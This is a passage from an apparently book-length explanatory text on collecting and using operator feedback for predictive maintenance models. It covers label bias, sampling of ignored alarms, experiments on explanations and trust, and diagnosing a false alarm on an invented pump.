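For models that estimate remaining useful life, this is a form of censoring, meaning that observation stops before the failure. Karazian and colleagues write that most maintenance datasets are heavily censored, and that treating censored records as failures or discarding them biases the estimates. Suppose two bearings fail after 100 and 200 days, and the crew replaces two others that are still running after 300 days. Counting the replacements as failures gives an average life of 225 days, which is too low because the replaced bearings would have lasted longer than 300 days. Leaving them out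 gives 150 days, which is even further off.

Maintenance records can also make good maintenance look harmful. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) points out that machines more prone to failure may have received more maintenance, which it calls selection bias. A model trained on such records without a correction for this bias could predict that servicing pumps makes them fail more often.

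A report of "no fault found" can mean either that the alarm was false or that the inspector missed the fault. If inspectors miss one fault in five, for example, 12 confirmed faults would correspond to about 15 real ones. A system that treats all "no fault found" reports as false alarms will learn to ignore the early signs of damage that inspectors find hardest to see.

When a fault raises no alarm, operators have no alarm to leave feedback on, so the fault usually appears in the maintenance system only as a breakdown. At the invented plant, the model misses two of the 20 faults, but it appears to have caught 18 out of 18 if the analyst counts only faults that followed an alarm. In Senseye, missing data or a sensor stuck on one value can't open a case by itself, so a dead sensor could hide a fault without prompting any feedback on the machine.

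Missing records can also affect later explanations. In a sample case that Siemens publishes for developers, the software's explanation lists normal operational adjustments as a possible cause of the unusual readings, citing the absence of recent maintenance or notes. It adds that someone should verify this because the bearing data shows worrying trends. If a crew did maintenance but didn't record it, the software would be treating the missing record as evidence about the machine.

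Generating labels automatically avoids relying on operators' reports. In tests on past data, Nikitin and Kaski counted a computer as faulty if it produced enough errors and warnings over the following days. This gave every computer a label, including those that no engineer had examined. But the model's precision of about 85% measures how well it predicts error messages, which may not reflect how often an engineer would find a fault.

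### What language models can recover from old work orders

Many plants have years of work orders that could fill some of these gaps, but *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes the records in most plants as close to unusable for analysis. Staff abbreviate and misspell words, bury the machine's identity in the text, and choose labels that contradict the work they describe. The fields for the symptom, root cause and action taken are usually empty.

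Raj's system extracts information with fixed rules and can use a language model for a second reading. If the two readings differ, the system keeps the first and moves the case up the list for review. Each extracted statement includes a confidence score, the text it came from and whether someone has verified it. This lets an analyst treat a guess about a misspelt note differently from a technician's confirmed finding.

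Zhou and Patel use a language model to both create and assign the failure codes. The model drafts codes in a three-level hierarchy from ISO 14224, a standard for maintenance and reliability data. It then labels the work orders and uses those it labels with low confidence to create new codes. Finally, it links each type of alert to likely codes using the description of the rule that triggers it. This link shows which faults an alert should indicate, but not whether a particular alert led to a particular repair.

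Wind turbine operators have similar logs. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2025) compares how well language models label them, and *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) uses language models to correct and enrich the existing labels. Such methods can turn "brg noisy, rplcd" into "bearing, abnormal noise, replacement", but they can't determine whether the old bearing was damaged if the technician didn't record it.

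### How much 30 inspections can show

Suppose the crew at the invented plant inspects the pumps behind 30 of the 67 alarms and confirms 12 faults (fewer than in the earlier example of reliance). The inspections are accurate, but they don't show whether the other 37 pumps had faults.

Dividing 12 by 30 gives an apparent precision of 40%. But this describes only the alarms that the crew chose to inspect. If none of the ignored alarms was real, the precision is 12 out of 67, or 18%. If all of them were real, it is 49 out of 67, or 73%. The records alone can't narrow this range any further. The true value is 27%, because six of the ignored alarms were real. (If inspectors might also have missed faults in the other 18 pumps they examined, the upper limit rises to 100%.)

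The crew can narrow the range by inspecting a random sample of the ignored alarms. If it inspects *n* of them and finds *k* faults, the estimate is:

precision ≈ (12 + 37 × *k*/*n*) / 67

With two faults in a sample of ten, this gives 29%. The next table shows how the range shrinks as the sample grows:

| Ignored alarms inspected | Faults found | Cost at €500 each | Range for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
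| 0 | – | €0 | 18% to 73% |
| 10 | 2 | €5,000 | 21% to 45% |
| 20 | 3 | €10,000 | 22% to 34% |
| 37 | 6 | €18,500 | 27% |

The ranges for 10 and 20 inspections are 95% confidence intervals, so there is a small chance that the true value lies outside them. Ten inspections are enough to rule out the more optimistic possibilities, and they cost less than half as much as checking every ignored alarm would.

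The sample of ignored alarms has to be random. If the crew picks the ten pumps that worry it most, it will probably find more faults and overestimate the precision. The crew also has to inspect the sampled pumps promptly, before new faults develop. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* describes randomly assigning different levels of maintenance to machines as difficult. Randomly sampling ignored alarms is easier because it only adds inspections.

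At €500 per inspection, the sample of ten pays for itself, since catching two faults saves €20,000. At €5,000 per inspection, the plant would lose €30,000 on the sample. It could use the €50 handheld vibration meter instead, but the meter flags some healthy bearings, and the analyst would have to correct for these false alarms.

Sampling works less well for missed faults. Only two of the plant's 933 pump-weeks without an alarm contain a fault. A random sample of 100 would have about an 80% chance of including neither, so the plant would learn more by tracing each breakdown back to the model's earlier scores.

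### How explanations change the feedback

An explanation can influence people's feedback as well as their decisions. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* with 36 people recruited online, who judged from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The study used active learning, in which people label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain and the model is then retrained on their answers. One group saw only the person's details, another also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the features behind it. Everyone labelled 20 cases for a model that had just started learning and 20 for one that had already learned from 200 labels.

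Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing the chart helped participants who had done well in practice rounds label more accurately. Those who had done badly labeled less accurately with the chart and were more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that people's judgments stay too close to the model's. With only 12 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

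The anchoring did not significantly harm the model's accuracy, but the experiment was unlikely to detect a small effect. The more mature model reached about 80% accuracy in all three groups, and 20 additional labels barely changed that accuracy. A plant that retrains its model on years of anchored verdicts could accumulate many more errors.

As with reliance on advice, anchoring may be weaker when technicians can easily check the bearing. Suppose 18 of the 30 bearings they inspect are sound, but they record "early wear" on three of those 18 because the explanation pointed to the bearing. The model's apparent precision rises from 40% to 50%, although the model hasn't improved. If engineers retrain it on those records, it will learn to treat three sound bearings as damaged.

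Ghai and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the explanation. This is awkward in maintenance, where technicians may need the explanation to know what to check. A plant could instead have technicians record what they found, such as the vibration level and the state of the grease, before they give their judgment.

Another drawback of active learning is that the cases a model finds difficult are often difficult for people too. Among participants who saw no prediction, accuracy fell from 67% on cases chosen by the new model to 54% on cases chosen by the more mature one, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A plant that sends technicians only to borderline alarms should therefore expect more doubtful verdicts, and it can't use those inspections to estimate the precision of all its alarms.

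Explanations also changed the comments people wrote. Participants who saw only the prediction mostly commented on the person's job. With the chart, participants discussed a wider range of features, and most of the usable comments asked for a feature to count for more or less. These requests usually concerned one feature and were often imprecise, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". About 45% of the 258 comments on explanations were too vague to count as feedback.

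On average, people rated an explanation higher when the model's prediction was correct, so even a quick rating could help engineers find cases worth reviewing.

However, only one participant mentioned adding a feature that the chart didn't show. At the invented plant, the hot product would best explain the false alarm on Pump 17, but it wouldn't appear on any chart. An operator who sees bars for vibration, temperature and motor current may report that temperature counts for too much without saying why. So the form should also ask whether anything unusual happened that week that the sensors don't measure.

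## How the chance to give feedback affects trust and use

An operator who reports that Pump 17 was handling a hot product gives the plant useful information. Reporting it may also change how the operator feels about the system, for better or worse. Several experiments have tested this, but they gave people different kinds of control, and a result for one may not hold for another.

An operator could adjust a single output, report an error for someone else to handle, or change the model itself. Adjusting an output could mean, for example, extending the deadline for inspecting Pump 17 from seven days to nine.

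### Adjusting a single forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to forecast how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on their own.

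Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could completely overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

In another study, with 816 online crowd workers, people were more likely to choose the model even when they could adjust its forecasts only slightly. When they couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could change them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. Those with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

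All three groups with adjustable forecasts made smaller errors than the group without, mainly because more of them used the model. A rough calculation can separate the two effects, using average errors from a further study of the same task. People who left the model's forecasts alone were off by 18.2 percentiles, people who adjusted them by up to 10 were off by 17.9, and people who relied on themselves were off by 24.5. Combining these errors with the rates of use gives:

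fixed model: 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 ≈ 21.5

adjustable model: 0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5 ≈ 19.8

If the adjustments had left the model's error at 18.2, the second result would be 20.0. So about 1.5 of the 1.7 percentiles gained come from more people using the model. (People chose their own method in both studies, so this is only an approximation.)

The further study also tested whether the effect lasts once people have experience with forecasting. In it, 818 crowd workers made ten forecasts using an assigned method and then learned how large their errors had been. People who had to use the model unchanged then became less satisfied, while people who could adjust it did not. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

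How a maintenance firm should apply these results is less clear. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had no information that the model lacked, whereas the operator of Pump 17 knows about the hot product. Someone with that knowledge needs to be able to reject the alarm, and two extra days are no substitute. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments made forecasts more accurate and their small ones didn't help.

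Letting people change a model's forecasts without limit has a drawback when they lack such knowledge. The working-paper version includes a study in which 1,040 crowd workers ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Those who could change half of the forecasts by any amount chose the model 77% of the time, but their errors were about as large as those of people who couldn't change anything. The researchers can't say whether people would accept a much less accurate model if they could adjust it, which matters for the invented plant because nearly three quarters of its alarms are false.

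Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had no information about how the model reached its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) addresses this gap by studying transparency and adjustability together. It concludes that a tangible sense of control may do more to overcome aversion than revealing how the model works.

There is less evidence on letting people change the model itself. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), forecasters who can choose the model and its settings may be more satisfied and make fewer changes to its forecasts afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always choose the best one. That skill would be useful at a plant that let technicians compare several thresholds on last year's alarms.

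### Reporting errors to a text classifier

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, studied people who gave feedback to a model, with and without an explanation. They recruited 180 crowd workers for each of two experiments. Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's emails into "hockey" and "baseball", and reviewed 20 emails that a simple classifier had already sorted. In the first experiment, the classifier had learned from 16 emails and sorted 76.5% of new ones correctly. In the second, it had learned from 200 and sorted 94.4% correctly.

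Half of the participants saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words in each email that most influenced the classifier. The researchers also varied the feedback. Some participants gave none, some confirmed or corrected each answer, and some chose three words the classifier should use. This made six groups of about 30 people in each experiment. The researchers said that the classifier would incorporate the feedback after the last email, but never showed participants an updated version.

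With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated, less trusting and less willing to use the system. Feedback had the opposite effect. Both kinds reduced frustration and raised trust, and choosing words also made people more willing to use the classifier. The table gives the share of each group who agreed that they would feel frustrated using it:

| | No feedback | Confirm or correct | Choose words |
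|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Smith-Renner and colleagues emphasize that people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback were the most frustrated. But their data don't show that explanations do more harm when people can't respond to them. Explanations raised frustration by 23 points in the group without feedback, compared with 35 and 25 points in the other two groups. The researchers also tested for an interaction between explanation and feedback, and found nothing significant for frustration, trust or willingness to use the system. The high frustration in people who had explanations but no feedback is therefore the sum of two separate effects, one from seeing an explanation and one from being unable to give feedback.

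Smith-Renner and colleagues predicted that seeing mistakes they couldn't fix would frustrate people. Judging by their comments, participants were mostly frustrated because the highlighted words showed how poor the classifier was. A plant that adds explanations to a system with many false alarms could see the same reaction. A feedback form might offset this frustration, since the group that saw explanations and could give the most detailed feedback was about as frustrated as the group that had no explanations and couldn't give feedback (48% and 50%).

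With the stronger classifier, frustration was lower and didn't differ significantly between groups, but this time the combination of explanation and feedback affected trust. About 90% of the people who had neither explanation nor feedback said they would trust the classifier, compared with 63% of those who had to choose words without seeing the classifier's own words. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback without understanding why the system needs it or how best to help. The equivalent mistake on a maintenance form would be to ask which sensor reading should count for less without showing how much each one counted.

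After the experiments, the researchers applied each participant's feedback to the classifier. Corrected labels raised the weaker classifier's accuracy to 83.6% on average, and words the participants chose raised it to 86.2%. The stronger classifier gained about a percentage point. In both experiments, participants wanted the chance to give feedback and rated its importance above 6 out of 7. Smith-Renner and colleagues note that these ratings don't show how often people would give feedback in practice.

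### Expecting the system to learn

Many participants believed the classifier would improve by itself. Near the end of the first experiment, the researchers showed them an email the classifier had labelled wrongly and asked how it would label the email now. Of the people who had given feedback, 82% expected the right answer, which is reasonable because the researchers had promised an update. But 53% of the people who had given no feedback also expected the right answer.

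Their written comments suggest that many of them remembered the earlier mistake, though some may have forgotten it. In these comments, 28% of this group expected the classifier to learn from its mistakes or had a similar misconception, while only 13% wrote that it had nothing to learn from. In the second experiment, one participant expected the classifier to improve because "the machine gains consciousness".

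The researchers thought explanations might encourage this belief, since people who can explain a mistake usually learn from it. However, they found no significant effect in either experiment. The belief seems to come from what people have heard about machine learning in general.

An operator who overrides the alarm on Pump 17 may assume that the system will learn from the override. When the alarm returns, the operator may conclude that the system learns badly, when in fact nobody has given it anything to learn from. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend making clear what a system does with feedback. A plant could do this with a line on the feedback form stating who reads the reports and when engineers will next update the model.

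### When correcting mistakes lowers trust

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, got a very different result. They showed 153 crowd workers 90 photographs with boxes marking the human faces. Participants believed an AI system had placed the boxes, but the researchers had placed them by hand and made mistakes in 18 photographs.

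One group only answered whether the boxes were right. The other group also fixed the mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections after every 30 photographs. Within each group, some people saw the system's accuracy rise from 70% to 90%, some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, and others saw it stay at 80%.

People who fixed the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. These effects were modest. Fixing boxes accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust and less than 4% in estimated accuracy. Still, a loss of trust can have serious consequences at work. Honeycutt and colleagues mention a case in which train operators disabled alarms they distrusted, and accidents increased significantly.

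Unlike the other group, the group that fixed boxes also believed that the system was learning, so either the fixing or the belief could have lowered trust. The same researchers tested the two separately in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). They reused the data from two of the original groups and recruited two new groups, for a total of 107 people, all of whom saw a constant accuracy of 80%. Telling people that the system was learning did not significantly change any of the ratings.

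The researchers write in the abstract that giving feedback in a task with objectively correct answers lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. But the new experiment found no significant effect on trust, and the effect on estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. The only significant difference was that people who fixed boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed. The claim about trust therefore depends on the 2020 experiment. The new experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and it isn't an independent test because it reuses some of the earlier data.

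Two further experiments, one with 144 crowd workers and one with 94 computing students, used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that contributed most. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the answer and rated the words, and a third also chose a better list of words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, estimated accuracy or how relevant participants found the listed words. Participants in every group thought the classifier was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

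### Memorable mistakes or satisfying control

Honeycutt and colleagues think that fixing a mistake makes it more memorable. A person who agrees with the boxes on a photograph can move on at once, but a wrong box takes time and effort to correct. Mistakes therefore get more attention than correct answers, and the system seems worse than it is. People may also have found the corrections a nuisance.

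The rival explanation is that people find control satisfying, especially when they can bring a system closer to their own way of thinking. Dietvorst and colleagues' results fit this explanation, as does a study that Honeycutt and colleagues describe in the 2026 paper, which looked at software that recommends academic papers. In that study, people who could adjust the weights behind the recommendations found the same papers more relevant.

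Both explanations could be true. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments, every participant, even those who gave the classifier no feedback, told the researchers the correct category of each email. Everyone was therefore looking for mistakes, and confirming or correcting the classifier's answers added little work. Control is thus the likelier reason for the higher trust. In the experiment with photographs, the comparison group also judged every answer, but the other group had to do additional work on each mistake.

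People trusted the weaker email classifier more when they believed it would learn from their corrections, but believing that the face detector was learning had no significant effect on trust. Timing may explain the difference. The email participants rated the classifier before they could see whether their feedback had worked, while the face detector participants had already completed three rounds, and the detector made as many mistakes in the last as in the first. If this explanation is right, part of the benefit of feedback comes from expecting an improvement and could disappear when none follows. No experiment described here tested that directly.

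Honeycutt and colleagues offer another reason for the difference between photographs and text. The location of a face is a matter of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words best reveal the topic of a passage, so choosing words may feel more like shaping the system than repairing it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference may be because the text classifier gave reasons for its answers and the face detector didn't.

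### What a maintenance verdict resembles

None of these studies involved maintenance operators. The participants were crowd workers, students or other people who came to a university laboratory, and most took part in a single short session with little at stake. Only Dietvorst and colleagues measured use by letting people choose a method that affected their pay. The other researchers relied on ratings and estimates.

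A verdict such as "inspected, no damage" most resembles correcting a box on a photograph, because both have a right answer and both require extra work to establish that the system was wrong. The inspection takes much more work, at two hours in the invented plant compared with seconds for correcting a box.

Memorable mistakes would not distort a crew's judgment much at that plant, since most of its alarms are false. The risk is greater at a plant with a good model. Suppose 90% of its alarms are real, and the form asks for a long explanation of each false alarm but only one click for each real fault. The crew would spend much of its reporting time on the system's rare failures, and might trust it less than it deserves. One remedy would be to make the successes memorable too, for example by attaching a photograph of the damaged bearing to the alarm that led the crew to it. This follows from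 Honeycutt and colleagues' hypothesis, but nobody has tested it on operators.

Writing a general rule, such as ignoring high temperature when the product is hot, is more like choosing words for a text classifier. It involves judgment and gives operators some influence over how the system works, so it might damage trust less, but it also takes more thought. Honeycutt and colleagues cite several studies in which more control increased people's mental load, which can make them engage less with the controls.

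The face and textbook experiments required feedback on every item, but many plants make it optional. Operators who choose to give feedback may already be annoyed with the system, so a survey that finds lower trust among those who give it often would be weak evidence that giving feedback lowers trust.

### When reports go unanswered

Research on human teams suggests that an ineffective feedback channel could be worse than none, for example if the operator reports the hot product in March and the same false alarm keeps returning until autumn. Honeycutt and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which people trusted a leader or procedure more when it took their input into account and less when it ignored their input. In the 2026 paper, they also cite a 2008 study by Simone Stumpf and others on software that learns from its users. By their account, people who felt that their feedback made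 no difference were more frustrated than if they had never been able to give it.

Slow responses can be a problem too. *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner, 2020), a dissertation that also covers the email experiments, compares three systems that handled people's edits to topic models differently. Topic models group documents by theme. Participants disliked slow updates most, followed by updates that didn't incorporate their edits as they expected. A plant that retrains its model twice a year would respond to feedback far more slowly than any system in that study.

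A 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues provides contrary evidence. Some participants corrected the system's boxes for three rounds while its accuracy stayed the same or fell. Their trust did not differ significantly from that of participants whose system improved, although the researchers had expected it to fall. At least some had noticed the lack of progress, because participants who saw constant accuracy were less convinced that the system had used their corrections than those who saw accuracy rise.

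That experiment lasted about 14 minutes, though, and every round used new photographs, so nobody saw a mistake come back after fixing it. The operator of Pump 17 would see the same alarm on the same pump with the same product, and would find it much harder to overlook that the report had made no difference.

A plant can reply to a report long before it changes the model. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on social groups in which people participated more when they learned how their contributions were used. For Pump 17, the plant might reply that an engineer has confirmed the problem with hot products and will correct it in the June update. If the plant decides not to correct the problem, it needs to tell the operator why, because otherwise the next false alarm will look like proof that nobody read the report.

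## Tracing a wrong recommendation to its cause

The plant's record for Pump 17 holds a stored explanation, in which temperature added 1.1 to the score, and a report that the pump was handling a hot product. The operator later adds that a contractor refitted the temperature probe beside a steam line during the recent overhaul. If the product heated the bearing, the reading was right and the model lacked some context. But the steam line may have heated the probe instead, which would make the reading wrong and call for a different repair.

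An engineer needs both the explanation and the report to trace the alarm this far. The explanation shows that temperature raised the score, but contains nothing about steam lines. The operator knows about the steam line, but not whether it affected the alarm.

### The misplaced probe

A quick check is to subtract temperature's share, as in the counterfactual explanation. This lowers the log-odds to −1.09, a 25% chance of a fault. That is below the 30% threshold, so a wrong temperature reading could account for the alarm. A faulty motor current sensor could not cause the alarm by itself.

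The subtraction is only a first check because a Shapley value is an average, and correcting the reading can change the actual score by a different amount. If the model treats heat and vibration as partly interchangeable signs of the same fault, together they might add 0.6 less than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley formula splits that 0.6 reduction equally between them. Temperature alone would add 1.4, and its half of the reduction lowers that to the 1.1 on the screen. Correcting the temperature removes the 1.4 but also the whole 0.6 reduction, so the log-odds fall by only 0.8, to −0.79. The alarm stays on because the model still gives a 31% chance of a fault.

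The true temperature may also have been higher than normal, so the engineer has to rerun the same version of the model on a corrected reading. To estimate the probe's error during the week of the alarm, the engineer can hold a thermometer against the bearing housing while the pump runs and compare the two readings over a few days. If the housing is as hot as the probe indicates, the probe is fine and the heat came from the product or the bearing.

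If the rerun clears the alarm, the plant should move the probe back and mark its readings since the overhaul as bad. It should not retrain the model on the verdict "false alarm". That would add an example of a hot pump with a sound bearing, although the bearing was never hot, and the model would learn to discount real heat. If enough such examples cut temperature's usual share from 1.1 to 0.5, the log-odds for a pump with an overheating bearing could fall from −0.5 (a 38% chance) to −1.1 (25%), and the model would raise no alarm.

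The steam line doesn't explain the vibration, which still adds 2.6. The crew never opened the housing, so somebody should measure the vibration again before closing the case.

### Seven causes and how to test for them

Most reports are less helpful than this one, so the engineer has to work through possible causes. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, particularly those that could invalidate later ones. A slowly failing sensor, for example, can look just like a model going out of date.

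| Cause | Pattern in reports and explanations | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or moved sensor | One input on one machine keeps tipping the score over the threshold | Compare with a handheld instrument and rerun the model | Fix the sensor and mark its old readings as bad |
| Wrong machine or units | Impossible readings, or readings that contradict what the operator saw | Stop the machine and see which signal drops; check the conversion | Correct the link or conversion and rescore the affected period |
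| Missing context | Correct readings; alarms coincide with a product or a planned load change | Compare alarms and faults with and without the event | Give the model the missing information |
| Badly set threshold | Many false alarms just above the threshold, with no common input | Compare scores with inspection results and costs | Move the threshold |
| Concept drift | Precision falls gradually on many machines | Compare the share of real faults at the same score, then and now | Retrain on recent data |
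| Wrong training labels | Similar past cases have contradictory findings | Recheck the past cases that most affected the score | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Misleading signal | An input with no physical link to the fault keeps appearing | Change only that input and rerun the model | Remove the signal or add examples that contradict it |

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts flaws more broadly, into defects in the training data, the model itself and the inputs it receives once in use. Defects in the model can include weights reset by a software error, so it helps to check that the right version is running.

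If a sensor is linked to the wrong machine, the system can give a sensible explanation for the wrong pump. For example, if Pump 17 stops and the vibration signal attributed to it continues, the signal belongs to another machine. This is a realistic worry because O'Donncha and colleagues found ambiguous links in IBM's deployment. Unit errors tend to be more obvious. A healthy 60°C is 140°F, so a pump can seem to overheat on the day somebody switches the units.

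A recommendation can be wrong even when every sensor works, because the model lacks context. For example, a planned increase in load makes a healthy pump draw more current and run warmer, which the model can mistake for a fault. If alarms become more frequent in those weeks but inspectors find no more faults than usual, the model needs the production schedule. Pumps can also fail during load changes, so silencing all alarms then, though easier, could hide real faults.

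A badly set threshold can be corrected without changing the model. If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is the cost of an inspection divided by the loss it can avoid. If an inspection costs €500 and can avoid a €10,000 loss, the best threshold is 5%, so the plant's 30% is too high. If the inspection costs €5,000 instead, the best threshold rises to 50% and the plant's is too low.

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between sensor readings and faults, which makes an old model less accurate. A new grease that makes healthy bearings run warmer would cause such a change. If 40% of the alarms that scored about 50% were real last year and only 20% are real this year, the same score now corresponds to a lower chance of a fault. Industrial data also vary with seasons and economic trends, as Pashami and colleagues note, so the engineer should compare the same months in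 each year.

Wrong training labels are hard to see in a feature attribution. Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of birds and dogs, 10% of which they had mislabelled. They compared its attributions for the mislabelled photographs with those from a model trained on the correct labels. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, are more promising. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an experiment in which Koh and Liang also mislabelled 10% of the examples, and influence functions helped to find the mislabelled ones. A plant could rank the old work orders behind Pump 17's score by influence and ask a technician to recheck the top few dozen.

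The last cause is a signal that accompanies faults in the training data but has no connection to them. For example, a plant might fit a new type of data logger to pumps that have already given trouble. The logger adds a faint electrical hum to the recordings, and the model learns to associate the hum with faults. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, includes a test for this. It measures how often the model gives the label associated with a signal when the signal is present but that label is wrong, and compares this with how often the model gives the same label when the signal is absent.

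The plant can check this on healthy pumps. If the model wrongly flags 12 of the 60 healthy pump-weeks with the new logger (20%) and 37 of the 920 without it (4%), the logger is a likely cause. This difference isn't proof, since the pumps with the logger may be older or work harder. Filtering the hum out of the recordings and rerunning the model would show whether the hum itself raises the score.

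### Grouping the reports

If the records are complete, an analyst can group reports by machine type, site, model version and leading input to see whether a problem affects one pump or the whole firm, which a single report can't show. False alarms from a single pump suggest a faulty sensor, while false alarms from every pump of one type suggest that the threshold or the training data don't suit that type. If false alarms jump at all sites on the day of an update, the likely cause is the new version, which the engineer can test by running the old version on the same readings.

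Grouping alarms only by leading input can hide the cause. Vibration has the largest share of Pump 17's score, so the pump would be grouped with the vibration alarms and nobody would think to check the temperature probe. It helps to group alarms also by deciding inputs, meaning those whose removal would clear the alarm. For Pump 17, these are vibration and temperature.

The following invented figures are for 200 inspected alarms at a firm with two sites:

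| | Temperature was a deciding input | Temperature was not |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 12 of 20 false (60%) | 42 of 70 false (60%) |
| Site B | 18 of 20 false (90%) | 54 of 90 false (60%) |

Site B looks ordinary overall, since 65% of its alarms are false, compared with 60% at Site A. The problem appears only when the analyst breaks down the alarms by both site and input. The engineer can then check the work orders for temperature probes at Site B, and may find that the same contractor refitted all of them.

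However, a search through many groups will turn up some that look unusual by chance. If 60% of alarms are false everywhere, about one in 280 groups of 20 alarms will contain 18 or more false ones. Four machine types, two sites, four model versions and six inputs make 192 groups. If each had 20 alarms, the analyst would have about an even chance of finding at least one group this extreme even if nothing were wrong. The inspected alarms aren't a random sample either. A group like this is a reason to check a few pumps at Site B with a thermometer, which takes little effort.

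Overall accuracy can hide errors concentrated in one source of data, as a medical example shows. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier built from two collections of chest X-rays. Its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, with no mistakes on one collection, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the images without COVID-19 in the other. Splitting the results by source was enough to expose the problem. An explanation then pointed to the underlying image model, which treated X-rays as similar because they carried similar text labels.

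### When people can correct the model's reasons

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested whether ordinary users can find and correct a model's faulty reasons. Their program, EluciDebug, sorts messages about hockey and baseball into two folders. It shows which words led to each decision and how strongly each word counts towards either sport. Users can add or remove words, drag a bar to change a word's importance, and undo any of these changes.

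The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make a classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. The classifier started with only ten labelled messages. Forty participants used the full program, and 37 used a version that had no explanations and only let them label messages. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, combining precision with the share of relevant messages found.

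| | Explanations and word controls | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 at the end of the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 when the classifier could use every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full program built a better classifier from about a quarter of the labels, and they didn't report a higher workload. But during the session, the classifier in the labels-only group could use just ten words at a time. When the researchers later let it use every word in the labelled messages, that group's 182 labels produced the better classifier.

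Maintenance is closer to the situation in which EluciDebug did well, because labels are slow to collect. At two hours per inspection, 182 verdicts would take 364 hours. But the participants had an easier task than a technician. Most people can easily tell whether "goalie" belongs to hockey, while the meaning of a peak in a vibration spectrum depends on the bearing. The experiment also introduced the explanations and the controls together, so we can't tell from it how much the explanations contributed.

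The classifier's predictions also depended on how many messages each folder held, and the program displayed this with every prediction. Even so, participants with the full program averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about this factor. Most had learned which words mattered but had missed the effect of folder size.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

The operator of Pump 17 already suspected the probe. Finding a flaw that nobody suspects is much harder, and the evidence on whether explanations help is mostly discouraging.

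In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for software that identifies dog breeds. One version relied on the background of the photographs, and the attributions highlighted it. Most participants noticed that the highlighted area was not what they expected, but some still recommended the software for sale. Participants firmly rejected the versions with other flaws, but they based this mainly on the wrong answers and little on the attributions.

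Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the role of suspicion with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one group that the model might rely on misleading signals and gave the other group no warning. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. In the unwarned group, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model.

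Among those with a warning, only one kind of explanation led to rejection, with a median of 2. It measures how much the model depends on a concept that the user names in advance. An operator's report could be most valuable here, because "the probe is next to a steam line" gives the engineer a concept to name.

The same study found that attributions can also raise false suspicions. On X-rays with a hospital tag, they highlighted the tag even when the model didn't rely on it. They were also poor at revealing a model's reliance on a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag. All of these tests used images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to time-series data such as sensor readings.

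*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues the opposite, that some explanation methods may reveal unknown flaws. It compares explanations from flawed models with those from sound ones. A plant usually has only the model it is using, so an engineer would have no sound version to compare it with.

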